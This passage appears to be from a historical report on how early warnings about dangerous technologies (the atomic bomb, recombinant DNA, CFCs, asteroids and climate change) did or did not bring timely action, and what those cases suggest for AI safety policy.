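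Wellerstein still considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution. It began with individual scientists censoring themselves, led journals to screen papers, and grew into the government secrecy of the wartime bomb project. The scientists who started it expected it to be temporary, but it outlasted the war, and officials later used the secrecy laws to threaten some of them.

### From Einstein's letter to a bomb project

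In the summer of 1939 Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany might obtain uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so the two went to see him on Long Island. Their planned message to the queen became a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed in August. An adviser, Alexander Sachs, used it to get Roosevelt's attention that October, and Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium.

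Szilard had got a warning about a weapon that did not yet exist to the president, who had acted on it. But the committee had little money, and its chairman, Lyman Briggs, ran it badly. Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein, warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how to make a chain reaction work if the government did not provide funds. He and Fermi soon got their money, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. Meanwhile, military intelligence was advising against employing either man on secret work. Its file on Szilard, quoted in The New York Review of Books, misspelled his name and described him as "very pro-German", although he lived in terror of the Germans.

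Ord's spending figures show roughly how far Roosevelt's awareness was from a national commitment. From October 1939 to September 1942, the American programme spent about $15 million. Over the next three years it spent about $1.8 billion, 120 times as much, and at its peak it employed about 125,000 people. The letter may have brought forward N, the date at which the government became aware, but L was still almost six years, with three years to a serious commitment and almost three more to a usable bomb.

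The decisive push came from Britain. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working there, estimated that a bomb would need "a pound or two" of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium best suited to a chain reaction. A French physicist had published an estimate of 44 tons the year before. Frisch and Peierls were too optimistic, but they had shown that a bomb might be practical, and Britain set up the MAUD committee to investigate. The committee reported in July 1941 that about 10 kilograms would be enough, and sent its report to Washington.

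Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded. When he learned why, he went directly to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and the two pressed the case in Washington. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took control of fission research from Briggs in what Wellerstein describes as something of a coup. In late 1942 Bush turned it into a programme to build bombs, the Manhattan Project, led by General Leslie Groves and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Szilard said after the war that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant. A Soviet spy in London had sent Moscow a summary of the same report in September 1941, so the Soviets read its findings at about the same time as the American scientists.

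Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's letter, where popular histories of the Manhattan Project often begin, had much effect. He told Grace that the navy's research laboratory was already interested in fission, and that without the letter some other part of the government would have set up a committee like the one it prompted. Even with the committee, the Americans had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. Grace also found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. Ord, however, credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the government involved, and points out that the committee's money paid for useful early experiments.

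Ord lists Bush with Briggs as someone who blocked faster progress, while Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan Project started. Bush could have done both, since the British report gave him a reason to change his mind.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt could say only that a bomb might be possible. The MAUD report estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, how powerful the explosion would be and how much production would cost, and a visitor who could answer questions about it brought it to Bush. The committee expected a plant able to make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times that. In late 1942, Bush told the government that the whole project would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final cost. Officials might have hesitated longer if they had known the true cost.

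### Bohr's plan and Szilard's petition

By 1944 the scientists no longer had to persuade anyone to build a bomb, and some of them wanted a say in what governments did with it. Roosevelt had already tried to prevent this. When Bush told him in 1941 that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon, Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists to keep out of it. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the politicians spent little time on the subject and much of the best thinking came from the scientists.

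Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist second only to Einstein in fame, worried about an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it and offer him a part in controlling it. In a memorandum to Roosevelt, excerpted in Understanding Society's *The atomic bomb* (2017), he argued that countries could be sure of one another's sincerity only once they discussed what concessions each would make.

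Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright when Bohr met him. Roosevelt was much friendlier. He told Bohr that he agreed, was hopeful about Stalin, and expected Churchill to come round. The next month Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park in New York State and secretly agreed to tell nobody about the bomb, to continue developing it after the war, and to put Bohr under surveillance. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, quotes this account from a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. Ord writes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but the conviction disappeared within a month and achieved very little. Advocates can easily overestimate what they have achieved in a friendly private meeting.

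In hindsight, Bohr's plan would have done the Allies little harm, because Soviet spies were already passing atomic secrets to Stalin. Ord is unsure whether the plan would have prevented the Cold War, or even whether it was a good idea given the information available in 1944.

Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush that governments should strictly control all uranium deposits, by force if necessary, but that this would hardly be politically possible until atomic bombs had been used in the war and the public understood what they could do. He was in effect arguing, in a letter quoted in Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, that people needed a warning shot. He began to think differently once Germany was beaten. In March 1945 he drafted another letter from Einstein to Roosevelt, on controlling nuclear weapons after the war, but Roosevelt died in April without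 seeing it. The new administration sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars already spent.

The scientists were divided. In June a government committee asked Fermi, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and the physicist Arthur Compton to look for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender, and they reluctantly concluded that there was none. Szilard had tried and failed to talk Oppenheimer out of attacking Japanese cities. He had also helped other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory write the Franck Report, issued that month, according to the Nuclear Museum.

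On 17 July, twenty days before Hiroshima, Szilard and 69 other project members addressed a petition to President Harry Truman. They asked him to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of peace in detail and had then refused to surrender. Szilard's first version had opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened it. The petition went through Byrnes, who disagreed with it, and never reached Truman. Groves dismissed many of its signers. He also looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, and asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had given the British classified information, according to the Nuclear Museum.

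### Did the scientists need power of their own?

Burja and Lerangis conclude from these failures that a person can reliably influence a decision only by being the one who makes it. Bohr and Szilard had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders, but officials still ignored them. Langosco accepts only a weaker version, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. Szilard himself might have favored the stronger version. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes his plan for a "Bund", a league of gifted people, chosen as teenagers, who would think about humanity's biggest problems together and become a kind of spiritual leadership.

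The scientists' influence seems to have depended more on what they asked for than on how much power they had. Officials listened when scientists offered a weapon that could help win the war, but mostly did not when they asked for restraint. Oliphant had no position in the American government, yet he changed its most important decision about the bomb. Bush had a great deal of power and wanted much the same thing as Bohr. He lobbied the secretary of war for international control of nuclear weapons, under which the United States would have given up its own bombs, and in September 1945 he warned Truman that the alternative was a secret arms race. Like Bohr, he did not get his way.

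A reader of Langosco's summary suggested that the military had no reason to treat Bohr and Szilard as authorities on when to use the bomb, because their expertise was in building it. The reader also thought that scientists had succeeded on other issues where their conclusions suited officials better. Chance played a part too. Szilard remembered that he had just won support for sending his memorandum to Roosevelt when, within five minutes of his return to his office, a colleague told him that the president was dead. A few failures that depended partly on chance cannot prove that outsiders never succeed.

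Ord studied the whole history of the bomb, including the people who built it and spied on it, and was impressed by how much individuals mattered. He thinks some of them may have moved the date of a working bomb by a year or more. He admits that his list favours people who turned out to be influential, so it is weak evidence of what a determined person could expect in advance to achieve. He concludes that the scientists who tried to steer events showed real foresight and had some successes, but were "not obviously creating good effects overall."

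Grace asked the narrower question of whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. She confirms that he foresaw it. Szilard predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones, and that such bombs might be critical in a war with Germany. Her evidence that he reduced the risk is much weaker and rests mainly on the papers he kept out of the journals.

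### A race with a rival who was not running

The atomic scientists' greatest success with governments may also have been their greatest mistake. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that Szilard and his colleagues urged the United States into a race for the bomb that Germany was not in. The German government decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its physicists expected to need three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it wanted the workers and raw materials for other weapons. The Americans began spending seriously in September 1942, three months after Germany's decision.

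Belfield thinks it is plausible that the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. He argues that in peacetime the United States would have struggled to justify spending 0.4% of its national income in a single year on an unproven weapon, and that the Soviet Union caught up quickly only because it stole so much from the Manhattan Project. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, the great powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. Nobody can check this, and a bomb that first appeared during the Cold War could also have started an arms race.

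Belfield sees the same mistake in the late 1950s, when Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks to prevent such an attack and did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four of these missiles and the Americans about forty. Belfield believes fear of this "missile gap" brought forward the build-up of missiles by around five years. Ellsberg, who became a well-known opponent of nuclear weapons, wrote that he and his colleagues had unintentionally made the world less safe.

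Einstein came to a similar view of his own part in the first race, and said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. But if Wellerstein is right that Einstein's letter made little difference, it also did little harm. Belfield's criticism applies more strongly to the scientists behind the British programme. Frisch and Peierls advised starting production as soon as possible because they thought the only effective answer to a German bomb was a similar one. Their work led to the MAUD report and, through it, to the Manhattan Project.

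Ord thinks the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. The Germans had government support early on, and they spent more on their V-2 rocket than the Americans did on the Manhattan Project, so they could have afforded a bomb. By July 1940 they understood that plutonium might work as a bomb material. In April 1942 they showed that a reactor design could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Ord accepts that racing had a predictable downside, because signs of an American programme slightly sped up the German one, but he considers it a sensible way to stop Hitler from being the only leader with nuclear weapons.

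Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. What followed is harder to defend. Britain and the United States built their programmes on the fear of a German bomb, yet they did very little spying on the German project, which Ord finds surprising. The Americans made no serious effort to find out how far it had got until after they landed in France in June 1944. When Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned later that year that there was no German bomb to deter, he left. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, though others had much the same information.

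In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Belfield and Ruhl advise governments to examine claims of an arms race dispassionately before responding to them. Belfield fears that a mistaken belief in a Chinese crash AI programme could set off an American one. The history suggests that checking on the rival early is not enough by itself, because the Manhattan Project continued even though everyone knew by May 1945 that Germany was out of the race.

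### The campaigns after 1945

Once the bomb was no longer secret, the scientists could take their case to the public and to Congress. Wellerstein says that international control was a very common idea at first, even among military men, and that people gave it up only when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. A more pessimistic study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cited by Langosco, concludes that better informed and more open policymaking would probably still not have produced an agreement on international control in 1945 or 1946.

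The scientists had more success with domestic policy. Many of them lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in running atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission instead. They share the credit with powerful allies, including Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act. The editors of Szilard's *Reminiscences* count the fight for civilian control among the great episodes of recent American history in which he was a leading participant. Civilian control did not limit weapons production, however. The American arsenal had passed 30,000 weapons by the late 1960s, according to the Princeton physicist Zia Mian.

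The scientists also split in 1949 and 1950 over whether to develop the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls this their first major schism. Edward Teller, who had helped Szilard with secrecy and with the approach to Roosevelt, became the best-known supporter of the new weapon. Officials who wanted to build it could now find eminent physicists who agreed with them.

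Their most lasting creation may be the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal they founded to inform the public and policymakers about nuclear war. Szilard published an open "Letter to Stalin" in it in 1947. Ten years later he helped promote the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian town where scientists from East and West first met to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, though he thought smaller, informal meetings would achieve more.

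Szilard also approached leaders himself. In October 1960 he spent two hours with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, in New York and proposed a direct telephone line between Moscow and Washington. The two governments set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they communicated. The crisis gave them a much more obvious reason to act than Szilard's proposal had. In 1961 he moved to Washington to influence the new Kennedy administration. The historian Barton Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, judges that his influence there "proved minimal".

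In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Pugwash had given scientists from both sides a place to talk during the years of negotiation, but public fear of radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis also pushed leaders towards a ban. The treaty was only partly a victory for Szilard's ideas. In 1960 he and Wigner had criticised the plans for a test ban because they expected the proposed inspection points to cause friction. Szilard wanted to bring the world's atomic scientists together to develop ways of detecting tests, and to offer a million dollars to anyone who reported a violation. He later argued that some testing could be useful because it would help both sides develop mobile missiles that could survive a surprise attack. The treaty left underground testing legal, and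 the world's stockpile of nuclear weapons kept growing until 1986, when it reached an estimated 70,300.

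## Which other early warnings brought action before the worst harm?

Szilard's campaigns resemble early work on AI safety more closely than most attempts to head off a danger. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, from a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, lists six features that make a past case comparable:

- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
- Highly credentialed scientists are not very concerned about it.
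- The prediction is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- The response is useful against this danger and not much else.
- People get one attempt, with little feedback on whether it is working.
- They start at least fifteen years before they expect the danger to arrive.

Some people doubt that AI safety work will succeed because very few successful efforts have had these features. AI Impacts reports this only as a suggestion. Its page gives just four examples: Szilard's patent, his secrecy campaign, the Einstein letter, and a 1914 H. G. Wells novel that Szilard had read, which Wells may not have meant as a warning. A shortage of successes is a reason to doubt AI safety work if people have often tried and failed, but a much weaker one if they have rarely tried.

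Recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and asteroids are the usual examples of warnings that people acted on. None of them has all six features.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. He wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Microbiologists, who had more experience of handling dangerous organisms, heard about the plan and urged him to stop. He called the experiment off in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that Berg could not say for certain that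 he and his staff were safe.

By the summer of 1973, new methods had made such experiments much easier. Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay worthwhile research. Everyone observed the pause, although the committee had no way to enforce it.

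In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether recombinant DNA experiments could resume. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, 21 of them were journalists. The overwhelming majority voted to resume most experiments, with containment matched to the risk of each. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, and Stanley Cohen voted against the organisers' statement.

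The scientists at Asilomar reached an agreement only partly out of concern for the public. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes a talk on the last night by Roger Dworkin, a law professor, about what might happen to scientists if their research hurt someone. The talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. Many also wanted to regulate themselves before the government did.

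The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into stricter, more detailed guidelines that took effect on 23 June 1976 (NIH, 1976). The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and compulsory showers. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

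The first guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies followed them too, but the sources give different reasons. Grace credits social pressure and the companies' larger safety budgets. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own powers to make private laboratories comply.

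Politicians were slower. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 and passed none. But Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its own rules in February 1977, after months of public meetings in which residents questioned the scientists. The rules included laboratory inspections that NIH did not require. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser tell this story in *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, a collection edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025), and conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation helped commercial biotechnology grow in Greater Boston, which now has the world's densest biotechnology cluster.

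Asilomar probably did not prevent a disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. NIH eased its rules in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had done no harm. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known the dangers were so small. MIRI, which published Grace's study, says the lasting effects were better general laboratory safety and, plausibly, less regulation and more public goodwill.

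*Scientific slop*, an article on generative AI in genomics, is more critical. It argues that Asilomar "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively", because molecular biologists dominated the meeting to protect their own freedom and abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. The loosening is weak evidence of failure, since the participants had expected from the start to relax the rules as they learned more. The scientists' interest in continuing their own work is a better reason for doubt. Robert Pollack, one of those who warned Berg, said he would probably have explained away his own worries if they had threatened his research.

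Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, though the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. She also gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of escape. This halves the harm if the organisms cause a stomach ache, but if one escape is enough to destroy civilisation, it only delays the disaster by about a month.

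Asilomar is good evidence that experts can notice a danger in their own field and act on it without years of outside campaigning. Nobody had campaigned about recombinant DNA in advance, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods. But earlier debates about the duties of scientists had made people readier to respond. The participants had lived through arguments about the atomic bomb, the Vietnam War and the ethics of genetic engineering. Maxine Singer, another organiser, had discussed such questions in 1970 with a bioethicist, who suggested writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems. Three years later, she co-wrote the public letter to the Academy.

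### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they are non-toxic, do not burn and hardly react with anything. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in *Nature* that this stability was the problem. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

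Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in 1975 the manufacturer Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs. Oregon passed the first state ban the same year. A National Academy of Sciences report supported the theory in 1976, and in March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all spray cans. The United States had acted against an invisible, long-term danger in under four years, partly because other propellants and pump sprays were cheap.

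CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and electronics cleaning, and progress stalled for years. The science also seemed to become less alarming, as the Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Around 1980 it cut back its search for substitutes, while an industry alliance fought further controls.

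In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring, by far more than any model had predicted. Two months earlier in Vienna, governments had signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer, but it set no limits on CFCs.

DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported international limits on CFCs. It had several reasons besides the science. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued in 1984 to force the US government to regulate CFCs further, and rules that applied only in America would have left DuPont's foreign competitors free to sell them. DuPont also stood to profit from substitutes, which it thought it could bring to market in about five years if regulation created the demand.

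The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators agreed to this before there was proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The most convincing measurements, from aircraft flying through the hole, became public weeks later. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, days after an international panel reported ozone losses over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990.

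Early advocacy helped here, although it didn't produce the treaty on its own. The Antarctic ozone hole was a warning shot, and governments might have reacted to it without Molina and Rowland's work. But by the time it appeared, chemists already suspected CFCs, industry knew which chemicals it might have to replace, and diplomats had a convention to build on. In terms of the timing condition, eleven years of earlier argument shortened L, the lag from awareness to effective action.

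### Asteroids

In June 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel published an explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. In Italy they had found about thirty times the normal amount of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, so they inferred that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth. Astronomers already knew that asteroids crossed the Earth's orbit, and now they had evidence that an impact could devastate life worldwide.

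NASA held a workshop on the danger of asteroid impacts in 1981, but little action followed. In March 1989 an asteroid passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. Congress then asked NASA how to find such objects. The resulting Spaceguard report of 1992 recommended six new telescopes to find most of the large asteroids within 25 years. The network would have cost about $50 million plus $10 million a year, but nobody funded it.

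In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. A US House committee soon asked NASA for a faster plan to find near-Earth asteroids. In 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of those wider than a kilometre within ten years. It reached that goal around 2011, and none of the asteroids it found was on course to hit the Earth in the coming century.

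The comet's impacts on Jupiter would have shown the danger even if the Alvarez team had never published, but people who already took that danger seriously helped others see the impacts. Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet during a search for asteroids and comets, and Eugene Shoemaker had chaired the 1981 workshop. They found it sixteen months before the impacts, which gave observatories around the world time to prepare.

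### How long did action take?

The table shows the time between the first credible warning and the first national or international action that was binding or funded.

| Danger | First credible warning | First binding or funded action | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Microbiologists warn Berg, mid-1971 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | about 5 years |
| CFCs in spray cans | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | US ban, March 1978 | under 4 years |
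| CFCs worldwide | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 | 14½ years |
| Large asteroids | The Alvarez paper, June 1980 | NASA's survey goal, 1998 | about 18 years |

These lags depend on which dates are chosen. The lag for recombinant DNA is less than two years if counted from the public letter of July 1974. The figure for asteroids leaves out small searches NASA supported before 1998.

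Whether a lag is too long depends on W, the last useful date for action. The moratorium on recombinant DNA suspended the riskiest experiments while NIH wrote the rules, so the delay did little harm. With CFCs, governments acted too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole but in time to prevent something far worse. The delay over asteroids could be the longest because large impacts are so rare. If one wider than a kilometre hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, the chance of an impact during the 18-year delay was roughly 1 in 28,000. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, as some of its developers expect, a lag of five years could be too long.

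### Which of their advantages does AI have?

All three problems required agreement from only a few people. A single American agency could run most of the search for asteroids, and a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Recombinant DNA was a young field whose leaders knew one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found six cases in which private actors restrained a technology with little government involvement. Several factors made this more likely: a small field, an obvious risk, support from eminent scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals, and the threat that the state would otherwise intervene.

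AI's situation partly resembles that of the biologists at Asilomar. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and many eminent scientists are worried. But the biologists depended on one funder, NIH, which could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. No funder has that power over the leading AI companies, which compete for customers and investors. Berg told Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved, which in AI happened years ago. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that competition, commercial pressure and the size of the field would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today.

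Safety also required little sacrifice, at least eventually. Makers of spray cans could switch propellants and sell much the same product. Searching for asteroids took a tiny part of NASA's budget, and the biologists gave up certain experiments for a limited time. Some AI precautions are also fairly easy to take, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. But there is no known substitute for superintelligence that offers the same benefits without the danger. A developer that stopped short of building superintelligence would give up much of what it hoped to gain, while DuPont could sell its customers something else.

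Good measurements also helped. Anyone with the right instruments could check how much ozone was left, and astronomers could estimate how many large asteroids they had yet to find. Researchers can measure what AI models can do much better than the chance of losing control of them. Even a well-understood problem can look less urgent shortly before it looks much worse, as happened when the Academy lowered its estimates of ozone loss.

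AI has become more like the successful cases in two ways. When Grace compared it with Asilomar in 2015, the two differed most in timing, because the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do and AI researchers with a danger decades away. They also differed in how many leading scientists were concerned. Both differences had shrunk a great deal by 2026. The six features describe the early campaigners well, but fit people warning about AI in 2026 much less well.

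### The cases nobody remembers

Asilomar, ozone and asteroids became famous partly because somebody acted. A warning that nobody heeded may survive only as a letter in an archive, especially if the danger never materialised. Suppose that 20% of early warnings bring action, and that historians know of 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. The share of known warnings that brought action would then be

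(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%,

more than twice the true rate. These numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way. People remember an ignored warning very well if a disaster follows, and they may forget a successful one because nothing happened.

It is also hard to show that a successful warning prevented harm. Biologists took precautions and no epidemic followed, but none would have followed without the precautions either. Astronomers found that no large asteroid was about to hit Earth, which is useful to know but did not prevent an impact. Ozone is the one clear case of harm averted, and even that evidence depends on a model. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world that never limited CFCs and found that it would have lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

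A fairer test would start following warnings before anyone knows how they will turn out. One candidate is the warning about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Scientists warn that mirror bacteria could have no natural predators and might escape the immune system. According to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on meetings in Japan, they think such organisms could exist within 10 to 30 years and argue that nobody should create them unless new data dispel the concerns. Like early AI safety work, this warning came early and concerns something new, although well-known scientists took it up sooner.

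## Why did early knowledge of climate change bring so little early action?

Climate change is the clearest case of governments and companies learning about a global danger early and doing little about it for decades. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which absorbs some of the heat the Earth gives off and warms the lower atmosphere. Scientists advising the US president described this danger in 1965. The first treaty with binding limits on emissions, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005, more than 39 years later. For CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, the equivalent delay was 14½ years.

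### What governments heard and what they did

In 1965, a group led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote what Physics Today calls the first official warning about climate change from scientists to policymakers. It was a 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide at the back of *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a long report on pollution by the President's Science Advisory Committee that also covered sewage, pesticides and rubbish. Measurements in Hawaii and at the South Pole had shown carbon dioxide rising by 1.36% in five years, and the group calculated that about half of the gas from burning fuel was staying in the air. They expected an increase of about 25% by 2000. One set of calculations suggested that this would warm the surface by between 0.6°C and 4°C, but they thought those figures were probably too high and wrote that nobody could yet predict the effects quantitatively. The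 world had also cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960, while carbon dioxide was rising.

Revelle's group asked for several more decades of precise measurements and for research into ways to cancel out the warming, such as scattering reflective particles over the sea for about $500 million a year. They did not suggest burning less fuel in their conclusions. President Lyndon Johnson did not mention carbon dioxide in his covering letter, and he promised more research and more trained scientists to deal with pollution in general. This was a fairly reasonable response to what he had heard. Measuring the delay from 1965 therefore makes governments look somewhat worse than they were.

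The missing predictions came in 1979, when a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Jimmy Carter's science adviser had asked the National Academy of Sciences for the assessment. Nicholls (2019) writes that the group's predictions have held up well. The National Research Council, which published the report, explained in the foreword that the ocean would slow any visible change, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

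Carter's government was more worried about oil imports than about climate change. In 1980 Congress passed an energy law that subsidised synthetic fuels, many of them made from coal, and ordered another study of carbon dioxide. The National Academy of Sciences delivered that study in 1983 and advised caution rather than panic, so officials who preferred to wait could also quote eminent scientists.

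In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee that warming had already begun. According to Grist, aides to Senator Timothy Wirth had looked for a date when Washington was likely to be hot, and it was 38°C that day. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), Hansen said the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that he could link this to the greenhouse effect with high confidence. He put the odds at 99%. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) concludes that he was right to say scientists had detected the warming, though his model was probably somewhat too sensitive to carbon dioxide.

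Hansen got a much quicker reaction than Revelle or Charney. Craig (2008) recalls that within weeks, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide and George H. W. Bush had promised to mobilise other countries. But Congress passed no limits on emissions. When ministers met in the Dutch town of Noordwijk in 1989 to discuss freezing emissions, the United States, Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union would not agree to a firm target.

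Three years later, governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. It aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and industrial countries agreed to a goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States had insisted that the goal be non-binding, and its emissions rose by more than a tenth instead. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it.

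### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Companies also knew early. The researcher Geoffrey Supran testified to the Senate Budget Committee that Ford knew the basic science by 1961 and coal companies by 1966. Exxon scientists were warning their executives by 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate the company's forecasts had been.

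Researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these (seven internal memos and five published papers) projected both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide or other influences behind them. Of the 16 projections in these 12 documents, company scientists produced 12 with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

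Supran and his colleagues compared each projection with what happened between its publication and 2019, or its final year if that came sooner. They first compared the warming per decade. But a scientist could understand the climate perfectly and still guess wrongly how much fuel people would burn, so they also compared the warming per unit of "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap:

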